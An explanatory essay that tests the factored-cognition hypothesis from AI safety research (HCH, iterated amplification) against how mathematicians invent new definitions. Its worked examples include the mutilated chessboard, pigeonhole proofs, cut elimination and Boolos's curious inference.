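# New definitions and theory-building in mathematics as a test of factored cognition

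## Factored cognition and how a proof is split into lemmas

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people or machines can do difficult reasoning by splitting it into small, mostly independent tasks. It comes from research on AI safety, where the non-profit Ought made it a main project in 2018. Mathematics is an obvious place to test it because proofs are already split into lemmas, and one mathematician can use a lemma that another has proved. But much of the progress in mathematics came from new definitions and new ways of seeing a field, and it is far less clear that anyone could have produced those by splitting up the work.

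Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains why safety researchers care about splitting reasoning into steps. Designers can train a machine-learning system by scoring only its final answers, or they can build it out of steps that a human understands and supervise those steps. The second approach is attractive when nobody can judge the final answer, but it works only if the reasoning can be divided into steps.

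### A tree of workers

The purest form of the idea is a thought experiment called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person receives a question and has a short time, say an hour, to answer it. She can answer directly or write down subquestions and pass each to another person like her, who also has an hour and can ask further subquestions. People answer easy subquestions directly and return the answers to whoever asked. A tree ten levels deep, in which everyone above the bottom level asks ten subquestions, contains about 1.1 billion people, none of whom thinks for more than an hour.

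A worker is the person or model that answers one subquestion and sees only that question and its context. The context limit is the bound on how much a worker can read, learn or remember while answering. It matters most where people normally learn slowly. For example, a student solves an exercise halfway through a calculus textbook after weeks of easier exercises, which gave her habits and a half-conscious sense of which trick to use. A worker with one hour has neither, so the tree must replace them with written notes that other workers can look up.

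The limit applies to each worker, not to the whole tree. If workers can pass one another references to long documents, a big enough tree can carry out any algorithm, with each worker performing one step. So when a tree of unlimited size fails at a problem that some algorithm solves, it fails because its workers never came up with the algorithm.

Such a tree can't be built from a billion copies of one person, so *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed approximating it by training a model, a method it called iterated amplification. The method starts with a human expert, H, and an untrained model, X. H receives a question, thinks of a useful subquestion and gets X's answer to it. After a fixed number of these rounds, H writes an answer to the original question, and X is trained to give that answer on its own. At first X's answers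 are random and H can answer only easy questions. Once X has learned to copy those answers, H can split slightly harder questions into easy ones, X learns to answer the harder ones too, and the process repeats. At each stage, X is trained to match the answers that H and X produce together, which are modestly better than X's own. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to denote the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Imitative amplification repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M).

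One of the five toy tasks in the 2018 experiments makes the mechanism concrete. The model sees a reshuffling σ of 64 items and must tell where item x lands after many reshuffles. Since 2k reshuffles are k reshuffles followed by k more,

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)),

the question splits into two questions of half the size. Across the five tasks the method was almost as quick as ordinary training on correct answers. It also needed only thousands or tens of thousands of example splits, where ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written algorithm did all the splitting. Christiano and colleagues are frank that their experiments tell nothing about whether humans can split interesting real problems. They assume that a human who coordinates several copies of X does better than one copy alone. The assumption is weaker than it sounds: the gain can be as small as 10 per cent,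 and the copies may work one after another.

They also allow for thinking that isn't structured as a tree of subquestions. The splits are only used to generate training data, so the finished model may learn to treat a problem as a whole. Once X is sophisticated, H might also let it choose the subquestions. Both possibilities make the hypothesis more plausible, but X still learns by imitating the team of H and copies of X, so the training data won't include an idea that none of them produces.

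*An overview of 11 proposals* describes combining the training with oversight, in which Amp(M), the human with the model's help, inspects M as M changes. The overseer's work is assembled from small steps, and it has to keep up with the system it judges. Suppose M reaches a mathematical result through a concept that no worker thought of. If M writes down the concept and a full proof, the workers can check the proof line by line. But that check won't help them judge whether the concept was a promising choice or whether M passed over a better one. Christiano and colleagues give "advancing the scientific frontier" as an example of a task that currently has no good training signal, so this difficulty arises close to the method's intended use.

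### Why mathematics looks favourable

A definition fixes what a term means. For example, a whole number is even if it is twice another whole number. A theorem is a statement that someone has proved, and a lemma is a theorem proved mainly as a step towards another one. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians think is likely true but have not proved. A theory is a connected body of definitions and general results. A definition is neither true nor false, so a worker can't check it as she would a lemma. She can only judge whether it is useful, and sometimes not until years later.

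A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. One of them, Lean, has a large library of definitions and theorems that its users build together.

Lemmas are a natural example for anyone arguing that hard thinking can be divided. *Plausibly Factoring Conjectures*, which proposes a market where people post bounties for proofs, describes the mathematician's skill as factoring conjectures into simpler ones. In its schematic example, the goal is to prove that A and B together imply C and D. Alice proposes two smaller goals, proving that A implies C and E, and proving that E and B together imply D. Two people who never meet can then prove one each without reading the other's proof, because all they need to share is the statement of E.

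A mathematician can use a lemma without knowing its proof, and few other fields allow this kind of reliance. A physician who relies on a colleague's diagnosis, for example, usually wants to know how the colleague reached it. Workers on a proof therefore lose little by seeing only a small part of it, and a proof assistant can catch their mistakes. In the Liquid Tensor Experiment, mathematicians around the world used Lean to verify a difficult piece of Peter Scholze's work, with contributors taking the lemmas that suited their skills.

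Still, E appears nowhere in the original goal, so Alice had to think of it. The split is a lemma-level decomposition when E is a new statement that uses only terms already in the problem. The same proposal gives a historical example that goes beyond this kind of split. William Thurston showed that the Poincaré conjecture, a question about three-dimensional spheres, follows from his own geometrization conjecture, and Grigori Perelman later proved geometrization, which settled both. Thurston's argument reduces one statement to another, but his conjecture was also a new picture of what three-dimensional spaces are like, and the reduction does not explain where that picture came from.

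### A chessboard with two corners missing

A small puzzle shows the difference between splitting a problem and finding a concept for it. Removing two diagonally opposite corner squares from an 8×8 chessboard leaves 62 squares. A domino covers two neighbouring squares, so 31 dominoes have the right total area, and the puzzle is whether they can cover the board.

The puzzle was already old when the computer scientist John McCarthy posed it as a challenge for machines. In *A Tough nut for Proof Procedures*, McCarthy (1964) conjectured that it would be very difficult for programs, although it is easy to state in logic.

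A tree of workers can determine by cases whether 31 dominoes can cover a chessboard whose top left and bottom right corners are missing. The workers fill the board in reading order. The first empty square must take a domino that points right or down, because the squares to its left and above it are full or missing, so there are at most two cases. One worker takes each case, places the domino, finds the next empty square and splits again. With 31 dominoes to place, there are at most 2³¹ branches, a little over two billion, and many end early. Each worker's job is trivial. Every branch ends in a square that no domino can cover, so the workers report "no" back to the top.

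The tree shrinks a great deal if workers share answers. Once the top rows are full, the rest of the puzzle depends only on which squares of the next row the dominoes above already cover. A row of eight squares allows at most 256 such patterns, and there are seven boundaries between rows, so fewer than 1,800 different questions can arise. McCarthy (1999) reported in *Creative Solutions to Problems* that a program by Mark Stickel settled the standard board in 5.3 seconds on a Pentium 200, using plain logic on a formula with 256 variables. So factored cognition can solve this one board without any new concept.

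It stops winning as the board grows. On a board 2n squares wide the number of patterns per row is 2²ⁿ, so two extra columns multiply it by four. A cleverer split might conceivably avoid this, but for one important style of reasoning there is a proof that none does. The style is resolution, a rule that many theorem-proving programs use: from "P or Q" and "not P or R", conclude "Q or R". In the restricted form called tree resolution, a program must derive an intermediate statement afresh every time it needs it, much as workers must who cannot see one another's results. Dantchev and Riis (2000), in *A tough nut for tree resolution*, proved that such proofs for the 2n×2n board grow exponentially with n. In a later paper, *"Planar" tautologies, hard for Resolution*, they proved the same for resolution without the restriction, which answered McCarthy's conjecture after 35 years. Reusable lemmas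 do not rescue the method, then, as long as every lemma is a list of alternatives about which domino lies where. (Richer logics allow other kinds of lemma, and the bound does not reach them.)

A colouring argument shows that dominoes cannot cover a board of any even size once two diagonally opposite corners are removed. The squares alternate between black and white, so each domino covers one of each, and any set of non-overlapping dominoes covers equal numbers of black and white squares. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them from an 8×8 board leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

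Once the squares are coloured, this proof is a good example of lemma-level decomposition. One worker can check that a domino covers both colours, another can count the squares, and a third can combine the two results, all within minutes. But the problem is stated in terms of squares, corners and dominoes, and nothing in it depends on colour. McCarthy used this point to define a creative solution as one that uses concepts absent from the statement of the problem and from the general knowledge surrounding it. He defined the colour of a square as the remainder when the sum of its row and column numbers is divided by two. He thought that making this definition was a creative step but did not yet give the solution. The key step was the statement that dominoes always cover the two colours equally. His original formulation in logic could express neither the definition nor this statement, because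 its language could not describe the colours of squares or how many squares have a given property.

McCarthy argued that the concept is not in plain view even though chessboards come coloured, because people first take the colours as irrelevant, just as it is irrelevant whether a board is black and white or black and red. The mathematician N. S. Mendelsohn's recollection that it "did not occur" to him to colour the cells when he first met the puzzle supports this (quoted in an online notebook by DRMacIver, 2018).

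Another proof for the mutilated chessboard is easier to split into a tree of subproblems. McCarthy's lectures set off an informal competition for the least creative proof, and Shmuel Winograd of IBM entered one that doesn't use colours. The top row has seven squares. Horizontal dominoes cover an even number of them, so an odd number of vertical dominoes must extend into the second row. That leaves an odd number of free squares in the second row, so an odd number of dominoes must also extend into the third, and the same holds for each row down to the bottom. The number of vertical dominoes is therefore a sum of seven odd numbers, which is odd. The same argument applied to columns shows that the number of horizontal dominoes is also odd. The total must then be even, which is a contradiction because covering the board takes 31 dominoes.

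A worker who saw only the top row could make the first of these observations, and a worker on each later row would need only a report of "odd" from the row above. In effect, Winograd replaced the 256 possible patterns between two rows with a single fact, whether the number of projecting dominoes is odd or even. But somebody had to choose this fact to pass on. As McCarthy noted, the vertical count also produces no contradiction by itself, so somebody had to repeat the count sideways and compare the total with 31. Winograd started his proof from a film about teaching, in which a student remarks on the odd number of dominoes leaving the top row and the teacher steers him back to the standard proof. McCarthy eventually counted Winograd's proof as creative too.

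Programs have since proved the mutilated chessboard result without using the colours. According to *Clausal Proofs of Mutilated Chessboards* (2019), the well-known short argument rests on an abstraction that automated reasoning has trouble discovering, but another short argument is much easier to compute. A solver that lacks one concept may therefore still succeed with another. However, the new argument needs a stronger system of rules than resolution, and people chose that system.

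It is unclear whether a tree of workers could have found the colouring if each of them saw only a corner of the board and a few lines of notes. Winograd's row-by-row start gives some reason to think they could, though Mendelsohn's memory raises some doubt. The colouring is also a very small idea, which people understand within seconds of hearing it. Concepts such as continuity or the group took mathematicians decades to settle, and the people who settled them were thinking about whole fields. It is much harder to say whether short, separate subquestions could have produced those concepts too.

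## The argument that choosing concepts cannot be split up

The case for saying that short, separate subquestions could not have produced concepts like continuity or the group rests on four premises:

1. Need: some major results are out of reach without new concepts.
2. No prior subquestion: a new concept does not answer any subquestion that a worker could pose in the old vocabulary.
3. Whole-field judgement: whether a concept is good shows only in its effects across a field, often years later.
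4. One mind: the choice of a concept therefore needs one mind that holds the field, which workers under a context limit cannot supply.

If major results need new concepts, and only a mind that holds the whole field can choose those concepts, then it follows that no tree of workers will reach those results. The two middle premises are meant to support the claim that one mind must hold the whole field, but the step from them to that claim needs far more support than it usually gets.

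### What counts as a new concept

"New concept" is too loose a phrase for this argument, and the philosopher Philip Kitcher offered a way to tighten it. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, set out his description of a mathematical practice as five components:

P = (L, S, R, Q, M).

For Kitcher, a mathematical practice consists of a language (L), accepted statements (S), accepted ways of reasoning (R), the questions that mathematicians think important (Q), and their standards (M), including views about rigour and what mathematics is for. He sees progress as a change in the whole practice, not just the growth of S.

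Splitting a problem into lemmas enlarges S but doesn't change L, whereas reframing the problem changes both L and Q. For example, once someone has coloured the chessboard, L contains "the colour of a square", and people can ask which boards have more squares of one colour than the other.

Changes to L and Q come in several kinds, and the argument doesn't apply equally to all of them. The mildest is an abbreviation. Venkatesh, in *Human Mathematics in the Age of Reasoning Machines*, quotes an example from Edward Huntington, an American who studied systems of axioms in the early twentieth century. In a logic that has only "and" and "not", "a or b" is short for "not (not-a and not-b)". Anyone can put the long form back, so L gains a word but can express nothing more than before. Huntington still wondered why anyone had picked out this combination, and he thought that mathematics itself gave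 no answer. (In this tiny case workers could simply try everything, since there are only 16 ways to combine two statements that are each true or false.)

Introducing a new kind of object seems more drastic. The equation x² = −1 has no solution among the real numbers, so mathematicians added a number i that solves it. A generalization extends an old concept to new cases. An exponent at first counts repeated factors, so 2³ means 2 × 2 × 2 and 2^½ has no meaning. But multiplying powers of the same number adds their exponents. For this rule to still hold, 2^½ × 2^½ must equal 2¹, so 2^½ must be a square root of 2.

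The last kind is a changed question. People in Königsberg wondered whether a walk could cross each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. Leonhard Euler asked instead how many bridges touch each piece of land. A walker who enters a piece of land must also leave it, unless the walk ends there, so only the first and last pieces can have an odd number of bridges. All four have an odd number (5, 3, 3 and 3), so no such walk exists. Asvin G. uses this case in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* to distinguish concepts that make new moves available from concepts that only affect which move a solver tries first. A chess player's sense that a position looks dangerous is an example of the second, and it does not change L.

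A definition that seems to introduce a new object can also be an abbreviation. For example, mathematicians can build i out of ordinary numbers as the pair (0, 1), with pairs multiplied by the rule (a, b)(c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc). Then (0, 1)(0, 1) = (−1, 0), which plays the role of −1. In a rich enough language, nearly every definition is an abbreviation in this sense, however much it shortens proofs. So we can't defend the second premise by saying that old words cannot express the new concept, because they usually can, at tedious length.

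Some progress beyond lemmas does not come from definitions. In *The Two Cultures of Mathematics* (2000), Timothy Gowers contrasted mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems with those who mainly want to build and understand theories. He defended the problem-solvers, especially those in combinatorics (the study of finite arrangements), against the charge that their subject lacks structure. He argued that its important ideas are often general principles rather than precisely stated theorems.

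Paul Erdős's random method is one of these principles. For example, it can show that a group of six people need not contain four who are all friends or all strangers. A coin toss decides whether each pair are friends or strangers. There are 15 groups of four, each with six pairs, so a given group comes out all friends or all strangers with probability 2/64. The expected number of such groups is 15/32, which is less than one, so some pattern of friendships has none. The proof needs no new definition, but it uses chance to establish a certainty, which is a change in R. The contrast between solving problems and building theories also affects how long people wait to learn whether an idea works. A problem-solver can try a new idea on the current problem, while someone building a theory may not know for years whether the definitions were right.

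### Can a worker ask for a concept?

Fractional powers are a counterexample to the premise that no subquestion asked before a concept exists leads to it. The question "What must 2^½ be if multiplying powers still adds their exponents?" uses only existing terms, and one worker can answer it in a minute.

The chessboard is almost another such case. Asvin G. argues that repeated failure over a long effort is a sign that the vocabulary lacks something. A mathematician may then fall back on a general rule, such as looking for a quantity that never changes, but the rule doesn't specify which one. Workers who fail to cover the board could help by reporting which squares they left uncovered. Whenever 30 dominoes are down, two squares remain, and the number of steps between them along rows and columns is even. A worker who read a few dozen such reports might notice this and ask why. She could put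 the question in terms of squares and steps alone, and the colouring would answer it.

It is unclear whether anything similar would work for continuity, but there is a cruder way around the second premise. If old words can express a definition, a big enough tree can produce it by listing every definition up to a given length. With 20 symbols there are about 10³⁹ strings of length 30, nearly all of them useless, so the list only helps if somebody can recognize the good ones. The second premise therefore matters less to the argument than it seems to. Most of the difficulty lies in judging concepts, which is the subject of the third premise.

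### From the whole field to one mind

Asvin G. gives several tests for a good concept, including how much work a single step in the new vocabulary saves and how many different problems the concept helps with. Workers can apply the first test immediately, because counting colours visibly replaces a huge search, but the second takes longer. Carl Friedrich Gauss noticed from tables that primes near a large number X occur with a frequency of roughly 1/log X. Later mathematicians restated questions about primes in terms of the zeta function, a sum over all the whole numbers, which let them ask questions that would have been very awkward to ask about primes directly. When the zeta function was first used to study primes, nobody could have known just how useful it would turn out to be. So the third premise is plausible for large concepts, although "only" is too strong.

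Even if the choice of a definition depends on the whole field, it doesn't follow that one mind must hold the field. The sum of a million numbers depends on every one of them, yet workers who each add two numbers can find it. A judgement about a whole field is easy to divide if a short report can stand in for each part of the field. Sometimes no short report is enough. For example, two people who each hold a list of a million zeros and ones may have to exchange about a million digits to determine with certainty whether their lists match. Nobody has shown which of these cases the choice of a definition resembles.

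The delay weakens the inference. If a concept's effects appear only years later, even a mathematician who knows the whole field doesn't know them when she chooses the concept. Perhaps she guesses, and mathematicians later sort the good guesses from the bad. But many people do that sorting, and most of them know only their own part of the field. Venkatesh pictures concepts as a tree by which mathematicians collectively organize their ideas, with the lower branches meaningful only to small communities. In that picture, no one person knows the whole field even now.

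To rescue the step, a defender needs two further claims. The first is that people who know a field can pick out good concepts in advance much more reliably than chance. The second is that they do so using knowledge they can't pass on in short notes. The first claim is hard to test from famous cases, because the definitions we remember are the ones that succeeded. The second has some support from philosophy. Hadari and Koberda draw on Michael Polanyi's thesis that much of what people understand is more than they can put into words. They also report José Ferreirós's criticism that Kitcher's five components leave implicit the people who use them and what those people's minds can do, which is what the argument about one mind depends on.

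### Yudkowsky's challenge and Christiano's replies

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how a tree of workers could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives. The workers are clever, but they start the day knowing only arithmetic and can understand algebra by evening, when their time runs out. Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization because it has no obvious metaphor. Someone without calculus can think of a second derivative as acceleration, but no everyday picture explains Hessian-free optimization well enough for an engineer to use it. Even if such a picture existed, he thought, someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to come up with it.

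He did not allow the workers to carry out, step by step, a program that is itself intelligent, because then they would understand no more of the result than a dog trained to operate a computer. His concern was safety, since the workers' good intentions can't guide reasoning that none of them understands. The restriction also matters for mathematics. A tree of unlimited size can run any algorithm, so if a mathematician's thinking is an algorithm, some tree could copy it, and without the restriction the claim about one mind would be false for an uninteresting reason. With the restriction, the dispute is over whether workers can reach a new concept by steps that they themselves understand.

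Christiano accepted that the difficulties were real. He said the disagreement was about "the decomposability of cognitive work" and wanted to settle it by experiment on simple tasks. He expected that people could do things that seemed to him even harder than inventing Hessian-free optimization. He also agreed that amplification does no better than letting a human think for arbitrarily long, but he thought this would eventually be good enough.

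Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, explains how the work might go. In a stronger version of HCH, workers also read and write a shared memory, so knowledge can build up even though each worker forgets it. One worker lists possible angles of attack on a mathematical problem, and others try each of them. Listing angles can itself be split into noting features of the problem and checking whether anyone has solved a similar one. The set-up also allows a worker to ask which concept would help, which is the same sort of question. Zhu admits to being somewhat confused about how the shared memory would work in detail.

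The FAQ also argues that every difficult insight is a chain of easier ones. It supposes that a person with an IQ of 180 who knew only arithmetic could prove Fermat's Last Theorem in 2,000 years, and that each 20-point drop in IQ multiplies the time needed by 100. A person with an IQ of 120 would then need 2,000 × 100³ years, or two billion. The estimate holds only if more time can always make up for weaker understanding, which Yudkowsky doubts. The thinker in the example also remembers everything for two billion years, whereas a worker in factored cognition starts each task afresh.

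In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, a sceptic made this point about starting afresh. He accepted that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, might match one scientist working for a year. But he doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one with a week, because each would need time to catch up. If a worker has T hours and needs d hours to absorb what others have found, T − d hours remain for new work, and when d exceeds T, extra workers don't help. A defender replied that nobody needs to absorb everything. If a theory consists of two constraints, a different person can be responsible for each, and others can reason about "whatever satisfies both".

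The same defender argued that a search could replace a flash of creative insight if workers could evaluate what it found. He thought the interesting question was whether they could divide up the evaluation, and he warned that a powerful search might find bad candidates that the evaluators would accept. For example, if no object meets a definition, every statement about all such objects is true and has a one-line proof. Workers who scored definitions by how short they made proofs would therefore rate this one highly.

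He also replies that people can distribute anything they can formalize, and that intuition is just a faster way to reach what formal reasoning would also reach. This fits a finished definition better than one still being worked out. Venkatesh recalls that he and his co-authors worked out a large part of a theory about "hyperspherical varieties" before they had the five axioms that define them. Until then they relied on examples, operations that produced new examples, and properties that every example should have. Mathematicians can write down such a list and share it, but it is less clear that a stranger with an hour to read it could tell which axioms to choose.

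The defender conceded that if a scientist's skill exists only in her trained brain, and using it means holding an entire hypothesis in her head, the tree can't reuse the skill and has to rebuild it from scratch. This is the closest thing in the discussion to a reason for the fourth premise. To make it a good reason, Yudkowsky's side would have to identify a judgement about concepts that the tree couldn't make however well people wrote the notes.

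Christiano's side needs a demonstration in which workers use questions they understand to arrive at a concept none of them knew. One supporter of the approach hoped for good demonstrations on hard tasks of this general kind within a year or two. When a reader asked two years later whether any had appeared, another answered "I think not". A defender of the work admitted that progress had been much slower than hoped, even on easier physics questions. This is only weak evidence against the optimists, because the defender attributed the delay mostly to people and institutions.

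Different evidence from mathematics bears on each premise. The machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Hadari and Koberda date to November 2026 bears on whether new concepts are needed. If it uses none, one of the most coveted theorems could be reached without them. The history of continuity, compactness and the group can show whether earlier questions led to those definitions, and how long mathematicians took to recognize the good ones. For the claim about one mind, the most useful comparison is between Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt much of algebraic geometry around his own concepts, and the Bourbaki group, whose members argued over definitions in committee.

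## What new definitions add to a proof

If some major results are out of reach without new concepts, "out of reach" has to mean that the proof would be too long, rather than that no proof exists. An explicit definition equates a new term with an expression in old terms, and it never lets anyone prove a statement in the old terms that they couldn't have proved before. Logicians call this conservativity. If a proof uses a defined word such as "even" and the theorem doesn't mention it, anyone can replace the word with its definition wherever it occurs and get a proof in the old vocabulary. A tree of workers that reaches a theorem with the help of a definition could therefore, in principle, reach it without one.

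A proof can easily become too long when its definitions are written out in full, because mathematicians stack definitions. If each new term mentions the previous one three times, then writing out the twentieth term in full takes 3²⁰ copies of the original term, about 3.5 billion. A cleverer proof might still avoid both the definitions and the growth. Proving that no such proof exists is hard, and logicians have done it only for fairly weak systems of rules.

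### Four pigeons in three holes

The pigeonhole principle states that n + 1 pigeons cannot sit in n holes unless two of them share. To put the case of 4 pigeons and 3 holes into plain logic, let p(i,j) mean "pigeon i sits in hole j". Four clauses give every pigeon a hole, for example

p(1,1) or p(1,2) or p(1,3),

and 18 clauses forbid sharing, for example "not p(1,2) or not p(4,2)". A proof of the principle derives a contradiction from these 22 clauses. In resolution, the system that struggles with the mutilated chessboard, every line of the proof must be a clause of this kind, a list of alternatives with no "and" in it.

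As on the chessboard, workers can go case by case and share answers. If they seat the pigeons one at a time, only the set of full holes matters, so for n holes they face at most 2ⁿ different questions. That bound is 8 for 3 holes and about 10³⁰ for 100. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of any resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle also grows at least exponentially with n. In *Lecture 20*, Nordström and de Rezende (2023) attribute this to resolution's inability to count.

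In 1976 Stephen Cook had already found short proofs by allowing one more rule, called extension, which lets a proof introduce a new variable defined by a formula in the existing variables. The definition only fixes whether the new variable is true, so it can't exclude any arrangement of the pigeons. *Generating Extended Resolution Proofs with a BDD-Based SAT Solver* (2021) traces the rule to a talk by Tseitin in Leningrad in 1966 and presents a program that introduces definitions automatically.

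Cook's definition is

q(i,j) = p(i,j) or (p(i,n) and p(n+1,j)).

In words, take away the last pigeon and the last hole. A pigeon that sat in the last hole moves to wherever the last pigeon was, and all the others stay put. With 4 pigeons and 3 holes this gives six new variables,

q(i,j) = p(i,j) or (p(i,3) and p(4,j)), for i = 1, 2, 3 and j = 1, 2.

The proof must now show that the q's obey the same rules as the p's. Every remaining pigeon still has a hole. If pigeon 1 was in hole 1 or 2, it stays there. If it was in hole 3, then pigeon 4 was in hole 1 or 2, and pigeon 1 takes its place. No two pigeons share a hole, either. Suppose pigeons 1 and 2 both ended up in hole 1. If both were there from the start, or both came from hole 3, they were already sharing. If only pigeon 2 came from hole 3, it took the place of pigeon 4, so pigeons 1 and 4 were already sharing hole 1. The original clauses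 forbid all these cases, and the same argument works for any other pair.

The q's therefore describe 3 pigeons in 2 holes, with no two sharing a hole. A second round defines r(i,1) = q(i,1) or (q(i,2) and q(3,1)) for i = 1 and 2, and the r's describe 2 pigeons in 1 hole. This is a contradiction, because r(1,1) and r(2,1) must both be true but the pigeons can't share the hole.

According to *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (2022), the number of clauses grows like n³ in each round and like n⁴ in the whole proof, where n⁴ is 100 million for 100 holes. Each step involves only a few clauses, and a worker on the second round can ignore the p's, so the proof with definitions suits a tree of workers well. Without definitions, resolution proofs of the principle are impractically long when n is large.

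### When the logic is stronger

This result is partly due to the weakness of resolution. A clause cannot contain the "and" in Cook's definition, so q(i,j) can't simply be written out in the old variables. Frege systems, the ordinary textbook systems of logic, allow this because their formulas can have any shape. But each q mentions three variables from the round before, so writing out the last ones in full takes formulas of roughly 3ⁿ symbols. Cook and Robert Reckhow used this example to illustrate how much definitions seem to shorten proofs.

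Buss (1987), in *Polynomial Size Proofs of the Propositional Pigeonhole Principle*, showed that this example doesn't need defined variables, by finding a Frege proof without them whose length grows only as a power of n. The proof counts occupied holes instead of removing pigeons one by one. Its formulas express in binary how many holes the first k pigeons occupy, and the proof shows that this number rises with every pigeon, until n + 1 pigeons occupy more than n holes. Ordinary addition would have made the formulas slightly too long, so Buss used carry-save addition, a technique from circuit design that replaces three numbers with two that have the same sum.

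This is a real setback for the first premise, because the standard example of a useful definition turned out not to need it. It is less of a setback than it looks, though. Buss first described the proof with defined variables, for convenience, and only then expanded them. The finished proof contains no new vocabulary, but the person who found it was thinking in terms of counts and sums. It is also very long. Buss estimated its size at about n²⁰ symbols without trying hard to reduce it, which for 100 holes is 10⁴⁰, while the proof with definitions needs about n⁷, or 10¹⁴. (Shorter ones may exist in both cases.)

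For systems between these two, the evidence is incomplete. In resolution over parities, a clause can also state that an odd number of the variables in some list are true, the kind of fact Winograd passed from row to row of the chessboard. *An exponential lower bound for the bit pigeonhole principle* (2026) proves that this addition isn't enough for a short proof of a variant of the pigeonhole principle. For full Frege systems, nobody knows whether definitions ever shorten proofs more than polynomially. Buss thought it natural to conjecture that they sometimes shorten them exponentially, so for these systems the first premise rests only on a conjecture.

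### What happens without lemmas

Buss's proof avoids defined variables, but it relies on lemmas. *Cirquent calculus deepened* (2007) lists three devices behind all the polynomial-size pigeonhole proofs known until then: definitions, substitution and "cut". Cut is the logicians' name for using a lemma. It combines a proof of A with a proof that A implies C to give a proof of C, and A disappears from the result.

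Gerhard Gentzen showed in the 1930s that lemmas are dispensable too. His cut-elimination theorem gives a procedure for turning any proof in standard logic into one without cuts, the steps that use lemmas (set out in full in Aryal, 2026, *Studying proof data with proof theory*). Every formula in the new proof is part of the assumptions or the conclusion, except that particular values may replace variables. The new proof would not contain Alice's statement E, which split one goal into two without appearing in it. It would also contain nothing McCarthy would have called creative, because a cut-free proof has no concept that is absent from the problem.

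The price is repetition. If ten later steps use a lemma, the cut-free proof contains its proof ten times over. Much worse can happen when a lemma is about all numbers at once. Suppose that a property d holds of 0, and that it holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x. Reaching 1,024 directly takes 1,024 steps. But let J(x) mean

"for every y, if d holds of y, then d holds of y + 2ˣ".

J(0) is true by assumption, and J(x) implies J(x + 1) because adding 2ˣ twice is the same as adding 2ˣ⁺¹. Ten uses of this fact give J(10), so d holds of 1,024. Like d, J holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next, so the same argument works with J in place of d. About ten more steps give J(1,024), so d holds of 2¹⁰²⁴, which has 309 digits. Each further repetition adds another exponential.

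Statman (1979) and Orevkov (1982) proved that this kind of growth is unavoidable in general. A tower of exponentials is a number like 2 to the power 2 to the power 2. According to Aryal's summary of their result, the proof without lemmas can be larger than any tower of fixed height built on the length of the original. *Unsound Inferences Make Proofs Shorter* (2016) notes that the proofs with lemmas in Statman's examples grow only polynomially.

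A tree of workers operates by cut, so the theorem shows how enormous the gain from dividing a proof can be, provided that workers can reuse one another's answers. It would therefore be odd to use this result against factored cognition. The result also blurs the line between a lemma and a concept. Splitting the proof at "J(x) implies J(x + 1)" is a lemma-level decomposition, because that statement uses only the old vocabulary. But somebody had to think of the property J, which none of the assumptions mentions, and that seems very close to choosing a definition.

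Working mathematics is far from the worst case. Aryal compared proofs in mathlib, Lean's shared library, with their cut-free forms and found that some would become between 2³⁰⁰ and 2⁴⁵⁰ times larger. But proofs use 74 per cent of their intermediate claims exactly once, so most claims organize a proof without shortening it. The comparison removes only claims made inside a single proof and leaves the library's theorems and definitions in place, so it probably understates how much they shorten proofs. Aryal also measured 96 projects from a library of machine-written proofs that OpenAI released in 2026. Intermediate claims made 40 per cent of those proofs longer, against 13 per cent in mathlib, so the ability to produce many lemmas evidently doesn't ensure that they are useful.

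### Boolos's curious inference

Kurt Gödel noticed in 1936 that moving to a more expressive logic can shorten proofs enormously. The philosopher George Boolos gave the most vivid example in *A Curious Inference* (1987). It concerns a function f that grows extremely fast:

f(x,1) = 2
f(1,y+1) = f(1,y) + 2
f(x+1,y+1) = f(x, f(x+1,y)).

The first row, f(1,y), is 2y. The second is 2ʸ, and the third is a tower of y twos, so f(3,4) is 65,536. In the fourth row, f(4,4) is a tower of 65,536 twos. The remaining assumptions are that a property d holds of 1 and that whenever it holds of a number, it holds of the next. The conclusion is that d holds of f(5,5).

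The inference is clearly valid, since counting up from 1 eventually reaches f(5,5). But first-order logic, which can express claims about all numbers but not about all properties of numbers, offers essentially no better method than counting. Jeffrey Ketland, who later had a computer check the inference, puts the length of the first-order derivation at an exponential tower of at least 65,536 twos. Lemmas like J don't help enough, because each layer adds only one exponential to the tower. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) explains that the lemma that would shorten the proof enough is about all properties, so it can't be stated in first-order logic.

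We can state it in second-order logic, where the proof takes a page or two. Call a set inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains a number, also contains the next one. Let N be the collection of things that belong to every inductive set. Call x good if f(x,y) is in N for every y in N.

The number 1 is good, because f(1,1) is 2 and each later value is two more than the one before. If x is good, so is x + 1. This is because f(x+1,1) is 2, which is in N, and if f(x+1,y) is in N, then so is f(x+1,y+1), since it equals f(x, f(x+1,y)) and x is good. So 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are all good, and f(5,5) is in N. The things that have property d form an inductive set, and N lies inside every inductive set, so f(5,5) has property d. None of these steps requires calculating f(5,5). Ketland's *Boolos Curious Inference* splits the argument into fourteen lemmas, each of which a proof assistant verifies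 quickly.

Here the shorter proof comes from a change of language as well as a new word. An abbreviation for a first-order formula would not have produced it. In Kitcher's terms for mathematical practice, both the language and the accepted ways of reasoning have changed.

*Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of whether several programs that search for proofs in higher-order logic could find the short proof. None could solve the problem without help. When the researchers added two definitions, "inductive" and "f(x,y) is in N", a program called E found a proof in 13.8 seconds, generating the lemmas that Boolos had supplied by hand. With the two definitions merged into one, E needed about 0.3 seconds.

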